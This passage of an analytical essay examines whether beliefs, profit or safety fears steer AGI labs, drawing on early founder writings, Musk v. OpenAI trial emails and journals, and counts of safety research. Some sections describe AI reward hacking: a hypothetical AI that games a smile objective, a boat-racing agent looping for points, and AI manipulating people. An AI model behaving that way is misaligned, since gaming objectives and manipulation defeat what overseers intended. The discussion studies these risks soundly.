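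Other critics rely on the structure of futurists' stories. An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares the books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with Judeo-Christian accounts of the end of the world, because both describe upheaval followed by paradise. The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence of religious belief, since a sober forecast of war followed by reconstruction would have the same structure.

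The obvious objection to the eugenics history is that a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. AGI could be possible, and dangerous, even if the first people to hope for it had ugly reasons. Defenders of the TESCREAL argument can reply that they are explaining why people pursue AGI, and a false belief motivates people as well as a true one. That is a good reply about motive, but the history doesn't establish the claim about harm, which needs evidence from the systems themselves. A bank's loan software can discriminate by picking up something correlated with race, even if its developers have never thought about AGI. The recommendation to build for defined tasks doesn't depend on the history either, since a system with a specified job is easier to test whatever its developers believe.

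### Accelerationists and their opponents

The bundle also joins people who oppose each other. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) emerged online in 2022, and its name is a dig at effective altruism. Its supporters want faster technological progress, above all in AI, and trust markets more than regulators to guide it. The best-known statement of similar views is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) quotes Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventable deaths of this kind are a form of murder. Also in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community, wrote in Time magazine that a pause in AI development wasn't enough and "we need to shut it all down".

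Other members of the supposed bundle disagree about who should control AGI. Goertzel wants decentralised development and opposes regulation, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky have leaned towards central control. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked about being great friends with the cosmists, though he has never met one.

Gebru and Torres see the quarrel as one between branches of the same faith. In their view, both sides think that AGI is coming and will decide humanity's future, and both can use that belief to justify building it. Many people who fear extinction argue that careful developers have to build it first. But this defence makes the theory less informative. If the bundle includes both people who would stop every large training run and people who would lift every restriction, we can't use membership to predict how fast a company will build or what it will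 release. At most, the theory helps explain why people aim at general intelligence instead of narrow tools.

Another problem with accelerationism as an explanation is that the movement dates from 2022, when DeepMind was already twelve years old and OpenAI seven, so it can't have caused anyone to found them. Andreessen's firm also invested in AI companies, so it stood to profit from what his manifesto recommended. The movement may still have influenced investors and governments since then.

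### Deep hype

In Belsunces Gonçalves's theory, beliefs and money reinforce each other. Ordinary hype makes an opportunity seem about to close, and disappointment usually follows within a few years. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at some uncertain future date. Nobody can check the promise now, so attention and investment keep coming.

The theory identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Promoters fill these gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined technologies that borrow the authority of science. The vagueness is useful to promoters because a company that promises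 AGI can revise the date or the definition, whereas one that promises a particular medical treatment fails visibly if the treatment doesn't work.

Venture capitalists have to guess at future profits, so a convincing story attracts funding. That funding pays for better models, which make the story more believable. This loop explains why founders can sound like true believers and salesmen at once, and why it is so hard to tell from their speeches whether ideology or profit better explains AI's direction.

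However, deep hype is hard to test as an empirical theory. Predictions that AGI is near, predictions that it is far away, promises of paradise and warnings of extinction all count as evidence for it. Belsunces Gonçalves relies on selected statements by AGI leaders, without comparing them to statements about technologies that delivered what their promoters promised. The paper also mistakenly places the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training after a Senate hearing held that May, an error that matters in an argument about how one event fed another. Some of the promises do have dates. Belsunces Gonçalves reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50% in 2011, and that Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. The suggestion that deep hype often brings no tangible progress seems outdated given the labs'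 present revenue.

### What founders wrote before they had companies

The strongest point in favour of beliefs is that some founders published theirs before their labs existed. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a formal definition of intelligence in 2007, three years before Legg co-founded DeepMind. According to Fletcher and Khan, it defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. A chess program scores badly by that standard, however well it plays, so anyone who adopts the definition has a reason to prefer general systems. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

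The fullest early record concerns Amodei. On 27 October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he joined a strategy meeting of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and argued about how to prevent an AI catastrophe. The other participants were Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell. All five approved the summary of their disagreements that MIRI published (MIRI, 2014).

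In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses this meeting as evidence that fear of AI isn't a marketing trick. He argues that AI leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), only partly supports this, because Amodei spends most of it questioning Yudkowsky's scenarios.

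Yudkowsky described an AI that passes thousands of tests by making people happy, because at first that is its only way to make them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it covers everything with those instead. Amodei thought an AI that understood people so well but had such a brittle goal would be a strange piece of engineering. He also suggested that many dangerous systems would first make some basic mistake about the world and so never become a threat, which would mean that an AI that works tends to be safe. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has to work to be safe but can work without being safe.

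Amodei still took the danger seriously. He accepted that a highly intelligent AI could in principle pursue a worthless goal, and he proposed precautions, such as keeping the AI's stored internal state as small as possible to limit how much it could manipulate people. According to MIRI's summary, he and Karnofsky also thought it would be relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard.

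So the conversation was more an early engagement with the problem than an early warning. It is still good evidence that Amodei didn't take up the subject to sell a product, because he had no AI company and no job in the industry at the time. By 2017 he was working mainly on safety at OpenAI. In a podcast interview that year, which Alexander quotes, he said he hoped the growing number of organisations working on AI could be made to cooperate. His early motives don't settle whether such warnings serve the companies today.

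This record supports the ideological explanation and the safety explanation equally. Altman called superhuman AI a mortal threat and then helped found a company to build it. A person who expects machines to become very powerful may well find the prospect both attractive and frightening, and the early texts can't show which feeling was the stronger reason for founding the company.

The record is also selective, because researchers search the old writings of people who later ran frontier labs and naturally find something about AGI there. Goertzel, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky wrote far more about AGI and none of them built a frontier lab, so belief clearly wasn't enough, though it may have been necessary at the start.

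### Who paid first

DeepMind's early investors included Peter Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also funded research on AI risk. Elon Musk invested too, and said in 2014 that he had done so to keep an eye on AI, not for the return. But they all bought shares, which can be profitable even if the company has no revenue yet. A $2 million stake breaks even on average if it has a one in 500 chance of being worth $1 billion. DeepMind's investors didn't have to wait for AGI, because Google bought the company for several hundred million dollars in 2014. Their investments are therefore weak evidence against the profit explanation.

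OpenAI's first funders are better evidence, since a nonprofit has no shares to sell. Fletcher and Khan list Altman, Musk, Thiel, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Amazon's cloud business AWS, the Indian technology company Infosys and YC Research among those who initially committed $1 billion. OpenAI later said it received only about $130 million in donations. A company such as AWS might have hoped to gain a customer, but the individuals gave money with no prospect of a dividend. By the test for costly signals, their donations suggest belief, fear or a wish for influence.

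Fletcher and Khan overstate the case when they call this group of funders ideologically coherent. Hoffman and Thiel have backed opposing political parties for years, and two of the funders were large companies. The funders shared confidence in ambitious technology ventures, but that is weak evidence of a common view of humanity's future.

People who feared AGI also helped fund it. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky by then ran, granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined its board. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. These funders hoped to make the labs more careful, but their money also helped the labs grow. Critics who see a single ideology behind AGI can cite these payments as evidence, as can defenders who see sincere concern for safety.

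Donations kept OpenAI going for only a few years. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Fletcher and Khan argue that OpenAI then began to optimise for what investors reward, such as distinct products and measurable results. If they are right, belief mattered most while a few rich people could still afford to fund the research, and after that the direction of the work depended mainly on what could attract investment. OpenAI's internal emails and diaries show that change more closely.

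### Is concern about safety an ideology?

People who call safety concern an ideology usually mean that its holders would keep it whatever happened. A judgement about evidence, by contrast, should come with some idea of what would change it. In the 2013 transcript, for example, Yudkowsky said that making AI friendly would be easier than he expected if an AI's internal reasoning turned out to be easy to inspect. Amodei called this question, which research could help to answer, the linchpin of their disagreement.

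The same conversation also has signs of a closed belief system. Amodei complained that Yudkowsky's reasoning was circular, because all his evidence for having rare skills came from a field whose importance was in dispute. Steinhardt later told Yudkowsky that he seemed to judge people's ability by whether they agreed with things he considered obvious. Yudkowsky replied that he could understand why it looked that way from the outside, but that it didn't from the inside.

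Amodei's views seem to have changed after that. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which treats the risk of an AI exploiting flaws in its objective as a practical problem. In the same year he and Jack Clark, a colleague at OpenAI, described a program in a boat-racing game that drove in circles collecting points and never finished the course. This was a small, real version of the smiling-faces failure he had found implausible. If results like this changed his mind, he was responding to evidence. But he also spent those years among people who already worried about AI, and they may have influenced him.

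Evidence can settle only part of the disagreement. Suppose a precaution lowers the risk of human extinction by one in 10,000. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it saves 800,000 lives on average. A longtermist who also counts 10¹⁶ possible future people would put the figure at a trillion. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree enormously about what the precaution is worth. The longtermist calculation can also make nearly any gamble look like a duty, which is Belsunces Gonçalves's complaint about investors who claim to protect humanity's future. But saving 800,000 lives would justify a good deal of caution on ordinary moral grounds, so a person can take the risk seriously without accepting longtermism.

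### Companies without these beliefs

Many companies that don't hold these beliefs still build similar AI, which weakens the case that beliefs steer it. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT, Claude and Gemini, in 2017. According to Fletcher and Khan, these researchers worked in an academic culture that valued scientific contribution over commercial use. Microsoft, an enterprise software company, now has its own team working on superintelligence. Chinese labs also build similar models.

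Defenders of the ideological explanation can reply that these companies followed once others had shown the way. Fletcher and Khan, who trace today's dominant products back to the decisions each depended on, provide some support for this, though they mark claims about motives as hypotheses. Google had a working conversational system, LaMDA, in 2021 but held it back over worries about safety and its reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year, Google rushed out a competitor that it would previously have considered unready. Microsoft invested its $1 billion before any lab had shown that large language models could succeed commercially, but it was betting on OpenAI. On this reading, the believers made the technology arrive earlier, though nobody can say by how many years, and did not necessarily change what arrived.

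Fletcher and Khan also ask why the leading models ended up so alike. They map the careers of about 60 people across some 40 organisations and find a small, dense network with OpenAI at its centre and Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, as its main training ground. They hypothesise that people who move between the same few labs carry the same habits with them, and so produce similar designs, tests and talk about safety. But a map of careers can't separate this explanation from two others. The labs buy most of their chips from Nvidia, which makes some designs much cheaper to try than others, as Fletcher and Khan point out. Larger transformers also kept getting better, so even people outside the network had good reason to copy them.

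Better evidence would come from people with a different background. Mistral, a French company whose founders came from DeepMind and Meta, has put more weight on open models and efficiency, though Fletcher and Khan can't tell whether this is a different path or the usual one on a smaller budget. Yann LeCun, who has long doubted that larger transformers will lead to general intelligence, left Meta in January 2026 to start AMI Labs. If that company reaches the frontier with another design, shared beliefs will look like a large part of why everyone else chose transformers. If it gets the funding and still has to adopt transformers, the hardware and the results probably mattered more.

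## Internal documents from the OpenAI trial

People write more freely to colleagues than to the public, so private documents can be a better guide to motives than public statements. The fullest set from any frontier lab comes from Musk v. OpenAI. In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Microsoft, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The trial ran from late April to May 2026 in Oakland, California. Musk, who had donated about $38 million to OpenAI, accused the defendants of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, as long as he ran it, and was suing to hurt a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

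### Founding a counterweight to Google

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with a message of 25 May 2015, in which Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he then ran, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that the researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built, to remove some conflicts of interest.

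This argument for building first was made in private before OpenAI existed, and it supports the safety explanation. Altman and Musk were partly worried about a particular competitor. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Fortune (2026) reports that at the trial he traced OpenAI's founding to a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species.

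In these early messages, money comes up mainly as a recruitment problem. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff, and suggested raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding researchers received salaries of $275,000 and a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Taking that kind of pay cut suggests a motive other than money, though a researcher might do it for interesting work and good colleagues as well as for humanity.

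Recruitment also influenced what the founders said in public. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. The draft they were editing promised to benefit humanity "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". In 2026, Musk's lawyer quoted OpenAI's mission statement to the jury and said the defendants had broken that promise. Openness was also partly a recruiting tool. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was the right strategy for hiring in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup", but a decade later his lawyer argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open source.

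OpenAI (2024) answered the charge of a broken promise by publishing a November 2015 email in which Musk said that the planned structure didn't seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

### The 2017 talks about profit and control

In June 2017 Sutskever reported that a lab now needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. A month later he wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. Donors were unlikely to give anything close to that. The founders began to discuss a for-profit company because of their beliefs about AGI and its cost, which fits the argument about selection by funding.

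Rivalry with China played a smaller part. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and said the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit to "government project", with two question marks for the date of the last step. This exchange gives the security explanation some support, but only as an extra reason for a change they were already considering.

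The talks broke down over control. Musk proposed that the investors, mostly himself, appoint four directors and the holders of common stock three, which would have given him 57% of the votes while only those seats were filled. He expected the board to grow to 16, which would have cut his share to 25%, and he wrote that his initial control would "change quickly". Altman testified that Musk refused to put this in a contract, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said something about passing it to his children.

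Brockman testified that Musk also demanded a majority stake, to help him raise $80 billion for a city on Mars (Reuters, *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial*, 2026). If so, even his demand for shares was about more than getting richer.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI, although OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They reminded him that he feared the same thing from Demis Hassabis. They told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgment, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions.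 They said they hadn't pressed Musk about control because they thought their shares were good enough. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, since otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for their start-up.

In that email, money was a reason to accept Musk's terms and distrust was the reason to refuse them. In the private diary Brockman kept that year, money was also a reason to refuse. TechCentral quotes an entry in which he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and wrote that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things": their ability to choose, and "the economics". The refusal is therefore weaker evidence that distrust outweighed money than the email alone would suggest.

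Musk's lawyers presented the entry as proof that OpenAI's leaders cared more about profit than about the mission. In his deposition, Brockman said that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered", according to *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI lawsuits. That seems a fair reading of the documents. The refusal risked the support of OpenAI's biggest donor. Hope of better financial terms could explain it, but a desire for public credit can't, because the exchange was private.

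### Brockman's journal, November 2017

After the talks failed, OpenAI says, Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. He wanted two more board seats, a promise that they wouldn't quit for a time, and an agreement not to poach staff. Brockman wrote his 6 November journal entry, the most disputed exhibit in the case, while they were considering these requests.

Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he meant a public benefit corporation. He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk and convert it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt".

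Musk's side read this as a confession. OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and gave the opposite interpretation. It said Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms because they thought it would be deceptive to accept them and change the structure later. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, which was enough to send the case to trial but was not a finding that anyone had lied. OpenAI's reply doesn't fully address her point. In the passage of her order reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), she relied on assurances about the nonprofit structure that Altman and Brockman gave in late 2017 and early 2018, and they gave those assurances whether or not they ever accepted Musk's terms.

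The argument in court was about honesty, but the entry also has some evidence about motive. Brockman ranked their options, with a benefit corporation with suitable control first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to start something of their own third. He also noted that they preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla, Musk's car company, which by OpenAI's account would have brought an immediate budget of a billion dollars. They probably didn't care only about resources, since they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla, or only about personal wealth, since they ranked a nonprofit second. The ranking fits people who wanted above all to run the project themselves and would also have liked to own part of it.

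In April 2026 the New Yorker reported, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that Dario Amodei had hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser in 2017. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. According to Hedley, Brockman didn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

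If Hedley's memory is accurate, OpenAI's leaders heard a proposal for cooperation early, and one of the most powerful of them judged it by whether it would help the company win. That is evidence against the usual safety explanation, that careful people race only because nobody offers them an alternative. But it is one person's recollection of a conversation almost nine years earlier, and it fits poorly with an email Brockman sent Musk in January 2018. Brockman wrote that OpenAI was unwilling "to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", which could reflect either sincere idealism or clever salesmanship.

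### Testimony and verdict

Musk told the jury the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He said he had known about the early for-profit discussions, but that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Altman testified that the founders thought no single person should control AGI, and that Musk "did try to kill" OpenAI after leaving (Michigan Public, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026).

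Sutskever's testimony damaged both Musk and Altman. He said that Musk's push for a controlling stake had felt aggressive, and that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He thought Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) puts his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had a financial reason not to embarrass the company. But he also runs a rival, Safe Superintelligence, which may have given him a reason to do so.

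Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the plainest support for the profit explanation. He testified that Microsoft's backing had been commercial from the beginning, with cheap computing provided in return for expected promotional benefits (Quartz, 2026). The emails support his account. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, and Musk complained that the terms made him feel "nauseous" because they would make OpenAI look like a marketing tool. Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft later helped the founders betray the charity, while Nadella denied that its $13 billion of investment had compromised the mission. Whichever side is right, Microsoft was subsidising OpenAI for business reasons while OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit.

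On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, and OpenAI's lawyers had pointed out that its for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first investment were both public knowledge in 2019. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as "untimely". The related claim against Microsoft failed with them. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes a lawyer for Musk who promised to appeal.

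### Mutual distrust as an explanation

In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) thinks it is too cynical to say that the heads of AI companies are just after money, since they already have plenty. Drawing on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, he argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. He says they worry about safety, but more about somebody else winning. On this view, they selfishly want power, meaning the ability to achieve their aims before the others do, and they see little conflict between that and the public good.

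The trial documents strongly support the first half of this. Musk distrusted Hassabis. Sutskever and Brockman distrusted Musk and had doubts about Altman, and Sutskever later spent a year building a case against Altman. Alexander adds that Amodei fell out with Brockman over episodes like Hedley's proposal. Much of this happened before OpenAI had any profits to fight over. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, such distrust counts as enmity.

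The documents give weaker support to the claim that money was secondary. Musk was already very rich in 2017, and Altman says he has no direct stake in OpenAI even now, only an indirect one through Y Combinator. But Brockman was still wondering how to reach his first billion, and by the time of the trial his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Cowen says that any theory has to explain why the companies keep spending more on computing power. That test doesn't settle the matter either, because distrust and the expectation of an enormous market both explain the spending.

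Distrust explains the number of frontier labs better than it explains what they build. OpenAI was founded to counter Google, and people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Profit might explain the founding of xAI in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown there was demand, but it less easily explains Anthropic's founding in 2021. Distrust can't explain why these rivals' models ended up so similar, however.

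### Why the record is partial

Lawyers chose these documents to win a case, and small cuts changed their meaning. Musk's court filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the fuller notes of the September 2017 call, he asked how to move from a nonprofit to a company that was "essentially philanthropic" without losing the "moral high ground". OpenAI's versions, which it published while defending itself, also have gaps and redactions.

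The legal question also limited which documents became public. Musk had to prove that the defendants had broken a promise to donors, so the lawyers looked for messages about corporate structure and honesty, not about which models to train or when to release them. The judge stopped Musk from arguing about human extinction because she considered the subject outside the case. Most of the revealing documents date from 2015 to 2018, before OpenAI had a successful product. Outsiders have no comparable collection from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

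Another problem with diaries is that people write in them when they are upset. Within one entry, Brockman went from "not feeling so great about all of this" to "definitely the best this meeting could have gone". His question about a billion dollars may have reflected a settled ambition or a passing thought during a bad week. His deposition helps here because he had time to reflect and still said that the money mattered. His conduct also helps, since he admitted that he never made the $100,000 donation he had mentioned in an email asking others to give.

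## Counts of research papers, authors and topics

The OpenAI trial exposed the private thoughts of a few people at one company. Published research gives a wider view of AI's direction because thousands of people write AI papers, and nearly all the papers state their topic, sources and authors' employers. Researchers pick a sample of papers, define categories and sort each paper into them by hand or with software, which is called coding. They can then use authors' employers to see who does the work, citations to see which papers other researchers use, and patents that cite a paper to see where inventors found it useful.

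If profit determines the direction of AI development, company researchers should favour topics that improve products and avoid those that embarrass the company. If fear of dangerous AI determines it, safety research should grow as AI becomes more capable.

### The values in influential papers

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008–2009 and 2018–2019. They marked every quality presented as desirable in more than 3,500 sentences. Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Autonomy, justice and respect for persons did not come up in any of them. In 68% of the papers there was no stated social reason for the work, and in 98% there was no mention of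 possible harm.

Birhane and colleagues argue that these values concentrate power. Their best example is efficiency. Only 15% of the papers that praise efficiency describe needing few resources as a benefit, and many authors present it as a way to train bigger models, which helps whoever owns the most computers.

However, the emphasis on performance is poor evidence for the profit explanation. Only four of the 100 papers lacked it, so it must have appeared in nearly all the papers from 2008–2009, only 24% of which had an author from a company. Academics apparently wanted better scores before industry dominated the field. Birhane and colleagues also point out that authors write to please reviewers, so the coding shows what the research community rewards, which may differ from what the authors care about.

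The coding was only moderately reliable. Pairs of coders agreed 87% of the time, but most sentences lack most of the 75 possible values, so the coders would often have agreed by chance. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.45. They agreed much more closely on which values were most common, so the ranking of values is more reliable than the coding of any single paper.

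Software can handle far more papers than human readers can. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses a shorter list of ten values that software can look for in abstracts. Birhane and colleagues also tried automatic coding and found that it missed values authors expressed subtly.

### Industry's share of the research

By 2018–2019, 55% of the influential papers had an author from a company. Including funding, 79% had a tie to a company and 81% had a tie to a university. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Over roughly the same period, the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% to almost 70%.

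The gap is widest for large models. Companies built 11% of the largest ones in 2010 and 96% in 2021. University researchers often can't get enough chips. Academic demand for chips on Canada's national computing platform has grown 25-fold since 2013, and supply recently met only a fifth of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies now build over 90% of notable models, a broader group than the largest ones. It also finds that companies increasingly withhold their training code and the size of their models and datasets.

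These figures show whose motives matter most at the frontier, but they don't reveal the motives.

### Computer vision and surveillance

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) traced research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, to its applications. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them, and read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. According to Nature Asia (2025), which summarises the version published in Nature, 90% of these 100 papers and 86% of the 100 patents extracted data about people, such as their faces, bodies or homes.

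For the full collection, Kalluri and colleagues searched the patents for words that indicate surveillance. Among papers cited by at least one patent, the share cited by surveillance patents rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s.

Part of that rise could come from the counting method, which includes a paper if at least one surveillance patent cites it. If 30% of patents mention surveillance in both decades, a paper cited by two patents has a 51% chance of qualifying, and a paper cited by four has a 76% chance. An increase in the number of patents citing each paper would therefore produce much the same trend, even if inventors' interest in surveillance hadn't changed.

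Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, found a much lower share. They used software to identify the tasks in about 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019, and 5.5% of the papers dealt with surveillance. They counted six tasks, including face recognition and crowd counting, and left out general methods that also have other uses. Kalluri and colleagues would count a paper on sharpening blurry images if a security camera patent later cited it, but Acharya and colleagues would not.

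Both results could be right if few researchers set out to work on surveillance but much of what they invent turns out to be useful for it. Neither result favours the security explanation over profit, because Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance broadly enough to include a shop tracking its customers as well as a police force. Acharya and colleagues' national figures also give little sign that Chinese researchers were unusually interested in surveillance. In 2019, surveillance tasks appeared in 6% of Chinese computer vision papers and 4% of American ones.

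### Safety's share of AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of CSET, publishes the broadest count of safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research, and growth of 312% over that period. ETO's *AI safety* has newer data, for 2019–2024, and lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the world total. ETO also lists 459,932 AI articles of any kind with Chinese authors, 25% of the world total. These numbers imply that about 56,000 of 1.8 million AI articles worldwide, or 3%, are about safety. Safety articles make up about 4.5% of AI articles with American authors and 1.5% of those with Chinese authors, though ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

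Safety has a larger share of research at the leading machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, not including NeurIPS 2026. Safety's share rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. The paper defines safety more narrowly than ETO does, with separate categories for fairness and for truthfulness and reliability. The best current estimates are about 3% for AI research as a whole and 8% for the leading conferences.

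The largest increase, from 1.5% to 4.2%, came between 2023 and 2024, as companies were releasing chatbots to millions of people. The safety explanation predicts such growth, but so does the profit explanation, because a product with that many users needs safeguards. Judging by the papers' acknowledgments, philanthropists who fear AI funded only part of the growth. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders on the study's list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The list is incomplete, but most of the new safety papers seem to come from people outside the safety community.

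### Coding a single abstract

All these shares depend on what counts as safety research, which is hard to define. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ask whether AI safety benchmarks, or standard tests of safety, measure anything separate from general ability. In the abstract, they describe a "comprehensive meta-analysis of AI safety benchmarks", report that many scores rise with general capabilities, and propose a definition of safety research that would avoid the problem.

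ETO's *How we define AI safety* gives the rules its staff used. Coders applying them could disagree about the paper because a meta-analysis of benchmarks is partly a study of AI systems and partly a study of how other people research them. One coder could include it because the rules cover testing and evaluating AI systems in deployment. Another could exclude it because the rules leave out studies of safety research and say that papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify.

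Under the scheme of Birhane and colleagues, "empirically analyzing" clearly counts as valuing quantitative evidence. The phrase "emerging and future risks" names a social need, but a coder has to decide whether the abstract also justifies the paper's connection to that need, and if so how well. Ren and colleagues warn that developers can pass off ordinary progress as safety progress, but a strict coder would still record that they mention no possible harm, since the warning concerns other people's work.

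Such choices matter a lot when the category is small. Suppose 2% of AI papers are about safety. Software that finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest will report a share of about 3%. So the increase in ETO's figure from 2% to 3% could be real, or it could come from small changes in the data and the classifier.

### Safetywashing

To test the benchmarks, Ren and colleagues first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. The score was the weighted combination of results on a dozen general tests, in subjects such as maths, science and common sense, that varied most between the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the rankings. The correlation ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones. With four models, swapping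 one neighbouring pair in identical rankings lowers it to 80%.

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
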